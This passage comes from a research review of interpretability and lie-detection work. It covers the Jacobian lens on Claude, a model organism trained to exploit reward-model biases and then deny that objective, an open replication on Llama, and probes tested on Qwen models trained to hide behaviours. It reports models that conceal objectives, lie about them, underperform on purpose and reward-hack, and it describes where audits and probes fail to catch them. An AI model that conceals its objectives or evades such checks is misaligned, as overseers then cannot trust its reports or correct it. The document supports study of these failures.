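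Gurnee and colleagues also found part of the route to speech. It runs through attention heads, which are components that copy information from one token position to another. When they switched off the 1% of heads in the middle layers that copied J-lens vectors most strongly and faithfully, the rate at which Claude named the injected concept fell from 54% to 9%. Switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers did not lower it. On ordinary text, switching off the selected heads changed Claude's top next-token prediction at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads. In the toy model's terms, the selected heads lie on the path to speech, and a model can lose that path while most of its other behaviour stays the same.

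### Silent reasoning

Claude also uses the J-space for reasoning that it never puts into words. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it has to identify the spider and then recall how many legs spiders have. The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the lens's list. When the team swapped "spider" for "ant", Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swaps like this produced the answer that matched the replacement in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

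Swapping the intermediate took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. If the intermediate swap worked only because the "ant" vector contains some "6", the two swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

The team then repeated the split with a probe built without the lens. They averaged Claude's activations over prompts that implied the same intermediate through different clues, then subtracted the average over all intermediates. The J-space part typically accounted for 10–15% of the probe's variance. The table shows the results for 90 two-step questions alongside those for naming an item. The columns use different standards of success, so results can be compared only within a column.

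| What the team swapped | Naming an item: new item in top five | Two-step question: new answer in first place |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| The rest | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The fall from 28% to 6% is better evidence than the fall from 5% to 0%, because it can't come from blocking the output word directly. In a question whose hidden intermediate is China, the team held the coordinates for China fixed but left the score of the answer, such as "Beijing", free to change. Most of the effect of the rest therefore passed through the J-space.

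Many different computations can read the same J-space content. When the team swapped "France" for "China", Claude's answers about the capital, the language and the continent all changed to match. Anthropic argues that if Claude kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, one edit would have changed at most one answer. The swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries, but in only 76 of 192 overall and in none of the 48 with number words. Failures were concentrated among concepts that were only weakly present in the J-space before the swap. Claude may handle small numbers elsewhere, or it may represent them in the workspace along directions that the lens misses.

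Removing J-space content gave similar results. At each position, the team deleted the ten most active J-lens vectors, except those for words Claude was about to say. In the strongest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while scores for judging sentiment and answering multiple-choice questions hardly changed. Accuracy on arithmetic word problems fell much less when Claude could write out its steps, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

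These findings bear on hidden objectives because pursuing an objective in an unfamiliar situation also takes more than one step: the model has to combine the objective with the facts of the case to work out what to do. If that reasoning runs through the J-space, the objective is in a form that the unchanged model could report in answer to some question, and a denial looks more like concealment.

A training experiment also suggests that what a model is disposed to say affects what it does. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Haiku 4.5 partway through various tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on the reflections, which drew on written ethical principles. They then tested the model without asking it to reflect. In one test, an agent had planted a fake software bug and the model had to write a progress report. Training lowered the model's dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, from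 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 J-lens vectors for words such as "honestly" and "ethical" raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's at 0.25. The result was less clean in a second test, where training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, but removing the vectors raised it only to 0.23 and also made the untrained model worse.

### The language of a passage

Claude sometimes uses information without going through the J-space, even when the J-space contains that information. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages whose language was obvious but never named. The four tasks were to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage, and say whether the passage switched to another language partway through.

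Researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space while Claude processed a Spanish passage. Claude then named the language as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still noticed a French sentence inserted into the text. Across eight passages, the swap changed Claude's answers about the language and the author on essentially every trial, but had little effect on how it continued the passage or whether it noticed the inserted sentence.

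The name of the language appeared in the lens's list about equally often in all four tasks. So with this lens too, information can be decodable without the model using it, even though the team derived the lens from causal effects.

### The length of a line

In a second experiment, Claude used the length of lines even though that information was missing from the J-space. Claude read short passages broken into lines of a fixed width. When the task was to continue the text, it broke its own lines at about the right column, which it could do only by keeping track of the length. Yet the lens's list contained no numbers at any point in the prompt. Replacing any count in the forties with the matching one in the sixties did not change where Claude broke its lines.

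When the team instead asked how long the lines were, Claude answered "46" for one passage. Numbers now appeared in the lens's list at 20 positions, and the same replacement changed the answer to "65". When they asked for the first letter of the count, Claude answered "F", for forty-six. Numbers appeared at more positions than before, although Claude never wrote a number, and the replacement changed the answer to "S". Results across eleven passages followed the same pattern.

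A model can act on information that its J-space does not contain, so an auditor who reads the J-space while the model pursues a hidden objective may not find the objective there. But the model may still be able to report information that is absent from its J-space during one task. The unchanged model, for example, could report the line length when a question called for it. To show that a model cannot report its objective, researchers would need evidence that the objective stays out of the J-space even when someone asks about it.

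The analogy is imperfect because the passage was in Claude's context, so Claude may have counted the characters afresh when asked instead of retrieving the count it used for breaking lines. A model can't recover an objective this way, because the objective comes from training and no text in the prompt states it. The model would have to bring the objective into the J-space from its weights or from the representations that drive its behaviour. The line-length experiment doesn't show that asking a question can make this happen.

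Reading the J-space during the question also needs a control, because mentioning a concept tends to put it there. In the tests where Claude copied a sentence, naming a concept in the prompt had almost as much effect as telling Claude to concentrate on it. When told not to think about the concept, Claude had it in its J-space about as often as when the prompt merely mentioned it. In another experiment, the team showed Claude some JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was in Python. The word "python" rose sharply in the lens's list, but the reading from a probe for real Python code, with the probe's J-space part removed, barely changed. If someone asks a model whether it secretly wants to please its graders, words about graders will probably enter its J-space whether or not it has that objective. A useful control is a model that lacks the objective and gets the same question.

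Another experiment comes closer to testing concealment. It follows a suggestion by Dehaene and Naccache to use tests in which the subject must hold back an obvious answer. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude sentences that described a country, such as one about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and asked it to name either that country or a different one. After they removed the "France" vector from the earlier part of the workspace layers, Claude could still name France when asked for the country described. But when asked for a different country, it gave the answer it was supposed to avoid about five times as often as before, on average over 63 such sentences. Removing the vector for a different concept of the same kind had a much smaller effect.

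So Claude needed the concept in its J-space to avoid saying it. The same should hold for a model that decides during a conversation to withhold its objective, so removing the objective from the early workspace layers might cause the model to reveal it. A model that learned during training to answer "no" by reflex would not need the objective in its J-space.

### What the lens could miss

The Jacobian lens finds directions that, on average, make the model say particular words, so it is unsurprising that these directions control what the model says. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they expected some such relationship. The definition also ensures that whatever the lens leaves over has less average influence on words, which partly explains the gap between 59% and 5%. But the definition does not involve silent reasoning, and it does not guarantee that Claude could still continue a passage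 after a swap that changes what it names as the passage's language. The results on silent reasoning and continuing passages are better evidence that the lens has found something about how Claude works.

The lens can name only concepts that are single tokens. When Claude read emails in a test of whether it would resort to blackmail, the lens showed only "black", the first token of the word. An experimental variant, the template lens, learns a direction for a longer word from passages in which that word would come next. The team used it to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven in the model's representations during a question about the composer of *Swan Lake*, which changed the nationality in the answer from Russian to German. The ordinary lens could not do this. It also got much worse at finding hidden words as their length grew from one token to four, while the template lens continued to work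 about as well.

Few objectives fit into one token, and even a complete set of words wouldn't identify the objective, because the lens produces an unordered list that doesn't show how the concepts relate. For example, it found "reward" and "bias" in the model that Marks and colleagues trained to get high scores from reward models. Those words could belong to "I want high reward from biased graders" or to "graders have biases that affect reward". Only the first is an objective, so if the model denied having such an objective, the denial would be false only in that case.

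Gurnee and colleagues also warn that misaligned behaviour might stop passing through the J-space once training makes it automatic, as apparently happened with line breaking. Practice did not have that effect in one model they examined. The model first learned from documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then practised on such tasks, and finally received safety training that removed only some of its bad behaviour. The team gave it 40 ordinary programming requests and looked for words such as "fake" and "secretly" in the J-space at the start of its replies. A model without this training had essentially none. The words were common after the documents alone, more common after practice, and less common after the safety training.

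This is some evidence against the worry, but the words were present before the model had practised any cheating. They may partly reflect text about cheating in its training data rather than a plan to cheat on the current request. The team did not report whether removing them made the model cheat less.

### Outside assessments

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) collects comments that Anthropic invited from outside researchers. Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery of the J-space a landmark and consider its contents to meet their definition of access consciousness. They questioned whether content enters the J-space as it enters the human workspace, where a stimulus near the threshold of awareness either sets off a sudden, widespread response or dies away. The Anthropic team responded by blending the input representations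 of two countries in varying proportions. In early layers, the activations tracked the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the model, they switched sharply from one country to the other as the proportions changed. Dehaene and Naccache accept this as a sign of limited capacity, but say it is still unclear whether the limits resemble those in people.

They also point out that a model's access to its own processing is limited within a task. Earlier work at Anthropic found that when a language model adds two numbers, its account of how it did so has little to do with the actual computation. A model might similarly report its objective correctly but be wrong about how that objective affects its choices.

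Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, separate three claims about access. The weakest, for which they find strong support, is that some of Claude's representations are available for report and flexible reasoning. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. They see signs of this in the attention heads that copy J-space content, but they are not yet convinced. The strongest claim is that Claude has a workspace of the kind the brain theory describes. That would also require specialised modules that all receive the broadcast, which Gurnee and colleagues do not claim to have shown.

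The first two claims differ in what they imply about whether a model could report an objective. If a single mechanism gives all these representations access to speech, an objective probably has access too, as "Spanish" and "spider" do. If each gains access in its own way, those two examples are much weaker evidence about objectives. Butlin and colleagues add that representations found with a lens that selects influential directions would be influential in either case.

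Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, believes that models have a working memory of this kind and that the lens gives an approximate view of it. He replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, so they aren't specific to Claude. On some of the prompts he tested with Qwen, however, swapping the final answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate result, which weakens the case for a separate reasoning step on those prompts. He expects the lens to miss important content and produce false positives, and to be most useful for suggesting hypotheses.

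Nanda also suggests why some information might never enter the shared space. When many circuits produce and read a concept, it is efficient for them all to use the same direction. If only one circuit produces the concept and only one other reads it, the two can use a private direction. Training that rewards a narrow habit, such as adding chocolate to recipes, could create a connection like that. An objective that the model has to apply in many situations would be harder to keep out of the shared space.

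## A model trained to please reward models and deny it

Developers often finish training a chat model with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate some of the model's replies, a separate reward model learns to imitate their ratings, and the chat model is then trained to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Reward models make systematic mistakes, so a chat model could learn to aim for high scores instead of what people want. Marks and colleagues deliberately gave this objective to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and then trained it to hide the objective. They measured the model after each stage of training, so their results show when its knowledge, behaviour and denials appeared.

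### Training the objective and the denial

The team had another Claude model write 522,670 documents, including paper abstracts, company memos and chat logs, about a fictional Oxford paper that had found 52 biases in reward models. According to the documents, reward models favour recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong there, and penalise replies that advise people to see a doctor. The documents also stressed that users dislike these behaviours. The model trained on these documents gave the correct answers in a quiz about the study an average probability of 90%, up from 42% before training.

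Marks and colleagues then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases, first on about 74,000 example conversations and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for each bias it exploited. They held out the other five biases and tried to remove every example conversation in which one of them could have applied. These five favour colour words in Spanish replies, compliments in Chinese replies, an extra verse at the end of a poem about the poem itself, advice to call 911 in discussions of law, and silence about climate change.

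According to the documents, one of the 47 biases is that reward models give extremely low scores to replies which admit that flaws in training may have shaped a model's behaviour. The reinforcement learning enforced this bias with a score between −5 and 5, while all the other biases together could contribute at most 2. In a quarter of the prompts at this stage, another model tried to make the trained model reveal its objective.

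| Stage | Exploits the 47 trained biases | Exploits the 5 held-out biases | Discusses reward-model biases under determined questioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23% | 17% | not reported |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% | 42% |
| After the example conversations | 33% | 34% | 39% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% | 3% |

The middle columns give the share of suitable replies in which the model did what the bias favours. The original model doesn't score zero because, for example, some recipes contain chocolate anyway. Exploitation of the held-out biases rose from 17% to 45%, largely because of the documents. It rose only to 20% in a model that had the rest of the training without them.

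Marks and colleagues also tested biases that did not appear in training. They showed the model several news articles, one of which reported that reward models prefer a certain feature, such as the word "riveting", and then asked about a different article. In other versions, the article attributed the same preference to mathematicians, physicists, academic reviewers or language learners. The original model followed the preference about equally often whether it was attributed to reward models or to one of these groups. The trained model followed it more often when it was attributed to reward models, and the gap grew by 11 percentage points over training.

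### Admissions before the secrecy training

Before reinforcement learning, the model often attributed its behaviour to its training. When the team asked why it sometimes wrote Python variable names in an unusual style, it mentioned reward-model biases in 23% of replies. This suggests that the model could report its objective until reinforcement learning suppressed the report.

The table suggests otherwise. After reading the documents, the model discussed reward-model biases in 42% of replies to determined questioning, although it exploited them hardly more than the original model did. After learning to exploit them, it discussed them in 39%. A genuine report requires that the model would have answered differently without the objective, and these rates give no sign of that. The model may have applied what it had read about language models to itself. However, the rates include any discussion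 of the biases, so measuring how often the model claimed them as its own motive might still have shown a difference.

The documents also describe a fictional follow-up study that explains the denial. In it, models asked why they behave this way never mention reward models, partly because they don't know the reason and partly because reward models penalise the admission. The model was therefore trained on text that presents both explanations as established facts about language models, and it could repeat either one without any access to its own workings.

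When asked directly about the Oxford study, the finished model can still describe the paper and list all 52 biases. So it can report the facts about reward models, but it denies that they explain its own behaviour.

### The blind audit

Four teams who knew nothing about the training investigated the finished model. To succeed, a team had to explain why the model added self-referential verses to its poems and identify more than 90% of the related behaviours. Three teams had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, in which about one text in 10,000 was a document about the fictional study. The fourth could only talk to the model.

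All three teams with the data succeeded. One researcher using sparse autoencoders found the documents in 90 minutes. A second team with sparse autoencoders needed 31 researcher-hours, and a team that agreed not to use them needed 10. The fourth team, which did not have the data, failed after more than 70 researcher-hours and identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. Questioning the model also revealed some of the hidden information, and one team used what it learned to decide what to search for in the data.

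The audit therefore shows that internal features can lead an investigator to training documents that reveal the objective. It is weaker evidence that anyone read the objective directly from the model's activations, since every successful team learned it from the documents.

### What the features responded to

The fastest researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and went through the features that were active. After almost 200, he reached one that activated most strongly on training documents about reward-model biases.

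Marks and colleagues at first took this as evidence of hidden knowledge. They then ran an ordinary search, using a small separate model to rank the training texts by how close they were in meaning to the same sentence, and one of the fictional documents came 20th. Since this search found the document without using the audited model, the feature might have been responding to the topic that the sentence and the documents share, AI systems that behave oddly.

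Two later results are harder to explain by subject matter. The team trained a new sparse autoencoder with a million features and ran it on conversations where the model showed the behaviours without mentioning AI or rewards, such as an omelette recipe that included chocolate. In six such conversations, at least one reward-model-bias feature ranked between 18th and 62nd by total activity. Three of the six showed held-out behaviours. The ordinary search usually failed on examples like these.

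The other result concerns the marker that opens the assistant's turn, which has no subject matter of its own. Across 100 everyday requests, 83 features were active on this marker more than 90% of the time, and two of them were reward-model-bias features. The team noticed this pattern before hypothesizing that a model stores information about itself there, so the result suggests the hypothesis but doesn't test it.

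A feature that is active on chocolate omelettes might recognise the behaviour without causing it. To test for a causal role, the team changed one feature at a time and measured

effect = log p(behaviour | feature × (1 + α)) − log p(behaviour | feature × (1 − α)),

where p is the probability that the model produces the text showing the behaviour. With α = 1, this compares doubling the feature with switching it off. With α = 4, it compares five times the normal activity with minus three times, a value that the feature never takes on its own.

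With α = 1, a reward-model-bias feature was among the 100 features that most promoted the behaviour in three of the six conversations. With α = 4, and counting effects in either direction, such a feature was in the top 100 in all six, ranking between 3rd and 63rd. But the team chose these settings after seeing the results, and for some behaviours, strengthening the feature made the behaviour less likely, which they could not explain. The evidence is strongest for the chocolate omelette and the extra verse, where a reward-model-bias feature ranked in the top ten on every version of the measure. The extra verse is a held-out behaviour, so at least in that case, a representation connected with the documents seems to affect a behaviour that nobody demonstrated to the model.

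These experiments link the features to the model's behavior, but not to its statements about itself. The team tried two ways of changing those statements by altering the model's activations. Strengthening features related to honesty didn't help, though they tried this only briefly. Adding random noise made the model disclose its objective more often, but still in under 1% of replies. As in the toy model, failing to elicit a report this way is weak evidence that the model wasn't suppressing one.

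### "Reward" and "bias" at the start of an answer

In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applied the Jacobian lens, which lists the words an activation disposes a model to say, to the same model organism. Gurnee and colleagues used it at the start of the model's replies to three kinds of prompt: neutral ones such as "What is 17 times 23?", ones that invite a trained behaviour, such as a request for a banana bread recipe, and ones about the model, such as "Tell me about yourself". "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words for all three kinds, most often when the prompt invited a trained behaviour. Neither word ever appeared in a baseline model without the objective, and the older logit lens found neither in the trained model at the same positions.

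An answer to the multiplication question gives the model two opportunities to please a reward model, because the 47 trained biases include one in favour of reassuring people that maths is difficult and another in favour of writing numbers with a decimal place. Finding the words there is therefore poor evidence that the model represents its objective even when the objective has no bearing on the task. The prompts about the model itself are better evidence of this.

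This reading is stronger evidence that the model can use the information in what it says than a probe or a sparse-autoencoder feature would be. Those can pick out a direction that no later layer uses to produce words, whereas J-lens vectors are defined by their effect on what the model says, and in Claude Sonnet 4.5 they strongly affected its reports. If the same is true of this model organism, then information about reward and bias is in a form its answers can use just as it begins to answer a question about itself, which fits concealment better than an inability to report.

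But the support is indirect. The lens averages over ordinary text, whereas the secrecy training targeted questions about the model's own behaviour. A mechanism that blocks the information only when the model answers those questions might not show up in the average. Gurnee and colleagues did not report testing whether removing "reward" and "bias" changed this model's behaviour or its denials.

The words "reward" and "bias" also don't amount to the statement "I optimise for reward-model scores". They could reflect only the fact, learned from the documents, that reward models have biases. They could also come from the secrecy training. Sonnet 4.5 needed a country in its J-space to avoid naming it, and this model might hold these words there as subjects to avoid. Others such as "assistant" and "bot" appeared with them, but the lens's list would look much the same for "the assistant wants reward"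 and "the assistant must not discuss reward".

Readings from each stage of training could help separate these explanations. Knowledge would be enough to explain the words if they were there after training on the documents alone, while avoidance would be the better explanation if they appeared only after the secrecy training. In the model that learned to cheat on programming tasks, words about deception were already common after training on the documents. The comparison for the reward-model organism used only the finished model and a baseline without the objective, so it can't show at which stage the words appeared.

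### An open copy of the model

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights Meta has made public. They used the same documents but replaced the later stages with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies to make one more likely and the other less likely. The model then exploited both trained and held-out biases more often than it had after training on the documents alone. Training it to imitate only the high-scoring replies instead made it exploit the held-out biases less often.

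The copy confessed readily under automated questioning until a final stage of training taught it to conceal its objective. After that, it almost never confessed, and forms of questioning that had worked on the original revealed almost nothing. Sheshadri and colleagues take the earlier confessions to show that the model knows its objective. But the copy also confessed when it had been trained only on the documents, so its confessions raise the same doubt as the original's.

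They also found a feature that was active when the copy exploited biases, for example by adding a country's population in brackets, recommending films or urging people to vote. The same feature was active on the documents about the fictional study. It came from a sparse autoencoder trained on the original Llama, without those documents, so training on them can't have created the feature. But in the original Llama, it was active mostly on technical and scientific text, including text about machine learning. The team didn't test whether changing the feature changed the behaviours.

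Unlike Claude, the copy followed new preferences only slightly more often when news articles attributed them to reward models than when they were attributed to other groups, and the margins of error largely overlapped.

### Signs of concealment in the copy

An independent analyst searched the public copy for internal signs of concealment and posted the results on an online forum. The data were 3,573 prompts, each with one reply that concealed the objective and one that confessed it. The analyst fed each reply to the model without the preceding conversation, averaged the activations over the whole reply, and split the average into 65,536 features. After correcting for the number of features tested, the analyst reported that 43 were more active for the concealing replies.

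The design can't distinguish a state of concealing from the wording of evasive replies. In this test, the model processed finished texts that used different words, rather than choosing what to say. One of the features was most active on praise for the question, and another on stock phrases about being an AI language model. When the analyst included the full conversation, the effect disappeared. The statistics also need checking, since one of the five features listed as examples had a p-value of about 4.5 × 10⁻⁶, which doesn't meet the stated threshold of 7.6 × 10⁻⁷.

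In a second analysis, the same analyst compared stages of training and concluded that the features linked to deflection appeared only after the model was trained against disclosure. The table combines those results with the analyst's earlier measurements on the original Llama. Each number is the average feature activity on replies that conceal minus the average on replies that confess.

| Model | Praise for the question | Stock self-description |
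|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 0.0200 | 0.0015 |
| After the documents | −0.0002 | 0.0000 |
| After training to exploit biases | −0.0046 | 0.0001 |
| After training against disclosure | 0.0398 | 0.0122 |

Every stage uses the same replies, so changes down a column must come from training. But the original Llama, which had no objective to conceal, already showed half of the final difference for praise. The documents removed that difference, and the training against disclosure brought it back and enlarged it. Only the stock self-description comes close to the pattern the analyst described.

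The 3,573 pairs were also used to train the copy to conceal, so the features may have become more active because the model had learned to favour these particular replies. Testing on new replies would be better, and switching the features off to see whether the model confessed would be better still. Without that, the results could reflect a learned style of evasion, and they provide little evidence about whether the model has access to what it is evading.

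The analyst also tested whether the copy tries harder to please reward models than other judges. Each prompt said that reward models, peer reviewers or general readers preferred a certain feature, such as bullet points. Across 2,250 replies, the copy appeared to comply 80.0% of the time for reward models, 80.0% for peer reviewers and 78.4% for general readers.

This result is only weak evidence against a special objective, because the test was not very sensitive. A chat model tends to follow a stated preference much as it would an instruction, whoever holds the preference. The automatic checks were also crude. They counted a reply as using bullet points if it had more than three line breaks, and as cautious in tone if it contained a word such as "might". Many replies would pass without any stated preference, and there was no comparison group to show how many. The score was exactly 600 out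 of 750 for both reward models and peer reviewers, as it would be if four of the five checks always passed and the fifth never did. If so, the test could not have revealed a difference. The news-article test was better designed, because it mentioned the preference in passing and then asked about something else.

### One goal or many habits

All of this leaves open whether the model has a single goal. Marks and colleagues distinguish a model that does whatever it believes reward models rate highly from one that has only learned a list of things reward models rate highly. Only the first should adopt a new behaviour after learning that reward models favour it. They argue that Claude has a single goal based on the held-out biases, the need for the documents, and the news-article test.

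One weakness in the evidence is that some example conversations containing held-out behaviours got past the filter. The team then trained a version without any example conversations, and its exploitation of the held-out biases still rose. But reinforcement learning could have rewarded that version for replies that combined a held-out behaviour with a trained one. Another weakness is that the model trained without the documents also came to favour reward models somewhat in the news-article test, and the team could not identify why.

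A third possibility, between one goal and a list of habits, is that Claude learned to act like the language models described in the documents. It would then exploit the held-out biases without pursuing high scores. Training on an earlier version of the documents, without a tag marking them as documents, did increase exploitation of the biases before any reward was involved. The news-article test doesn't rule this out, because every comparison group was human. A model that copied whatever it read about AI systems would also have responded more to reward models than to physicists. A useful control would attribute the preferences to a different kind of AI system, such as a spam filter.

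The answer affects how to interpret the model's denial. If the model has only habits, "I have no hidden goal" could be roughly true, although it would be false for the model to deny that it puts chocolate in recipes for no good reason. But under Marks and colleagues' behavioural definition, the model could have an objective without containing any single representation of it to report.

A model that pursued high scores and knew that reward models punish disclosure would have a reason to stay silent, and it would need information about its objective to act on that reason. But after the example conversations, when the model had read about this penalty and was already exploiting other biases, it still discussed them in 39% of replies to determined questioning. The rate fell to 3% only after reinforcement learning punished disclosure directly. Before then, the goal may have been too weak to control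 what the model said, since the model exploited even the trained biases only a third of the time. But the denial may equally be another trained habit, which the model could produce without using any information about its objective.

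## The same denial, false from one model and true from another

Suppose researchers train one language model to recommend a particular company and another to do something unrelated. When asked whether they have been told to recommend that company, both models reply that they have not. The first model's reply is false and the second's is true, although the two conversations may look alike. The false reply is a lie only if the model believes that it recommends the company. The model might instead have learned the denial as a habit, as the reward-model organism may have done.

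This matters for reportability because a model that lies about its objective must have the relevant information while answering. Proof that a denial was a lie would therefore be strong evidence that the model was able to report its objective.

### Evidence that a model believes otherwise

Cooney and colleagues count a false statement as a lie only if the model holds the contrary belief in the same conversation. Some earlier studies counted a denial as a lie if the model held the contrary belief in any context. Under the stricter rule, a model that treats the user as a woman while translating is not lying when it denies knowing her gender, unless it also believes she is a woman when asked.

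To test a lie detector, researchers need denials that they know to be lies. This requirement is circular, because they must first show what the model believes, which is already a form of lie detection. They can therefore build test cases only from lies that some method can already expose. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers currently lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that the proposed workarounds seem insufficient on their own.

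Evidence of belief can come from a model's behaviour, its activations or its training. Behavioural evidence can include a confession under special conditions. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, an article from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a model trained to use the word "incidentally" whenever it answers a physics question. The model convincingly denies this unless the questioner supplies a password. According to the article, it is reasonable to say that such a model knows its goal. The confession it gives after the password does show that the unchanged model can report the goal in answer to some input. But the model may have learned the confession and the denial as two separate responses, neither of which depends on whatever makes it write "incidentally".

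Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open models with hidden behaviours and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. One family was trained to do badly on tests, and its developers had written that the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". Marks and colleagues' reward-model organism was rated among the best verified because its behaviour extended to biases left out of its training, though this is better evidence of what the model pursues than of what it believes about itself.

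Many of these models started from Llama 3.3 70B, whose answers about itself are unreliable even before anyone gives it a hidden goal. Cooney and colleagues asked the original Llama whether it had an objective to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly, and it said yes. Sheshadri and colleagues' copy of the reward-model organism, which had been trained to have that objective, said no to the same question, though it did claim to have a secret objective to take over the world. When asked about four other behaviours it hadn't been trained to have, the original Llama falsely confessed 17.5% to 20% of the time, while two newer Qwen models did so at most 2.5% of the time. A confession from a model based on Llama is therefore weak evidence that the model believes what it confesses.

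### A model that knows the user's gender

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) devised the gender experiment that Cooney and colleagues later adapted. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on 500 first-person questions about subjects such as health, whose answers always suited a user of one gender. They added examples in which the model refused to reveal what it knew. No training text stated the user's gender, so the model had to infer it. The trained model then answered two-option questions that depended on gender about as well as the original model did when the prompt stated the gender.

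This model could state its secret under some conditions. Across all the secret-keeping models that Cywiński and colleagues tested, the most effective methods involved writing the start of a reply, or of the user's next message, and letting the model continue. An opening such as "My secret is:" doesn't contain the answer, so the model has to supply it. They also found signs of "female" in the middle layers while the model was denying that it knew the user's gender, although they chose their published illustrations for clarity.

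Cooney and colleagues wanted stronger evidence of belief, so they used Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They trained each of seven hidden behaviours separately into both models. In two of them, the model assumed that the user was a woman or that the user was a man. In the others, it invented citations on AI safety, flattered Anthropic researchers, promoted itself, steered users away from harming animals, or deliberately failed at maths in English. One of the 14 resulting models did not lie consistently enough to use, which left 13.

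For each gender model, the team wrote instructions that stated the user's gender and told the model to think about it explicitly whenever it was relevant, adapt its answers to it, and deny knowing it if asked. Another AI model wrote about 2,000 questions, and Qwen answered them with the instructions in its context. A third model lightly edited the conversations. The team then deleted the instructions and trained Qwen on the rest of each conversation, including the reasoning, so that Qwen learned to reason and answer as if it still had the instructions.

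When the model for female users translated into French, it wrote in its reasoning that the user was female before it chose the feminine forms "allée" and "contente". When a user asked whether the model believed them to be male or female, its reasoning included the sentence "I do know the user is female". It then reasoned that it should deny this, and did so in its answer.

The team kept only the conversations in which the reasoning showed a clear sign of the hidden belief. This doesn't prove that the model held the belief, since the training text contained the same kind of reasoning and the model might have memorised it as a script. The team therefore tested the gender and maths models on new tasks where the belief was relevant but nobody asked about it. The gender models acted on the trained assumption in 60% of cases when built on Qwen 3.5 and 78% when built on Qwen 3.6. The maths models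 reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems, including disguised ones such as a puzzle from a hedge-fund interview.

Earlier gender models did worse on these tasks. The female version from Cywiński and colleagues assumed the user was male 23% of the time, and another team's male version made the intended assumption 49% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours the Qwen models, because it counts assumptions stated in the reasoning as well as the answer, and the earlier models produced no separate reasoning. Cooney and colleagues ran this test only on the gender and maths models. For the other four behaviours, the evidence of belief comes mainly from the reasoning they had trained the models to write.

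Some of that reasoning suggests a belief about instructions rather than about the model's own aims. In an example in *Telling FIBS*, the model that invents citations writes that "the context specifically says" how to respond when a user asks whether its citations are real, but the conversation contained no such text. The model for male users likewise refers to "a specific piece of context". Their denials are still false, but these models may represent the hidden behaviour as a rule someone gave them. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that their training method probably leaves the models similar to ones following a prompt.

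### Probes that lose the signal after training

Cooney and colleagues first tested their detectors on models prompted to lie about facts, then on the models trained to hide a behaviour. One detector was the Apollo probe, an existing linear probe trained on activations from simple factual statements, produced under prompts that call for either honesty or deception. It averages its score over the whole reply.

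To use the team's own detector, the Did-You-Lie probe, the researchers ask the model whether it lied in its last message and apply the probe to the activation at the word "yes" or "no". They trained the probe on answers about which country a city is in. The prompts told the model to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then insist that it had been honest. Because "no" could follow either a lie or an honest answer, the probe couldn't succeed just by copying the model's "yes" or "no".

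Both probes did much worse on the trained models. The Apollo probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52, and the Did-You-Lie probe's fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A detector based on unrelated follow-up questions fell to chance level. AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75 for the Apollo probe and from 0.87 to 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe.

To find out why, the team gave the original gender instructions as a prompt to a Qwen 3.5 that had not been fine-tuned. The Apollo probe was again at chance (balanced accuracy 0.50), so it seems unable to detect this kind of lie even without fine-tuning. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its failure on the fine-tuned model. One possible reason is that a prompted model can look up the secret in its prompt, while a fine-tuned model has to recover it from its weights. The experiment can't separate this from other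 effects of fine-tuning.

The best detector was another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the reasoning and the reply and rated its confidence that the model had lied. Its balanced accuracy on the trained models was 0.82. But the team had kept only lies whose reasoning revealed the belief, and showed the judge that reasoning. The score is therefore weak evidence of how well the judge would do on a model that left its objective out of its reasoning.

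Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about a model's beliefs, such as a claim that there is at least a 95% chance the model does not believe it has some goal. They think detectors could still be useful alongside other ways of auditing a model.

### More falsehoods and larger probes

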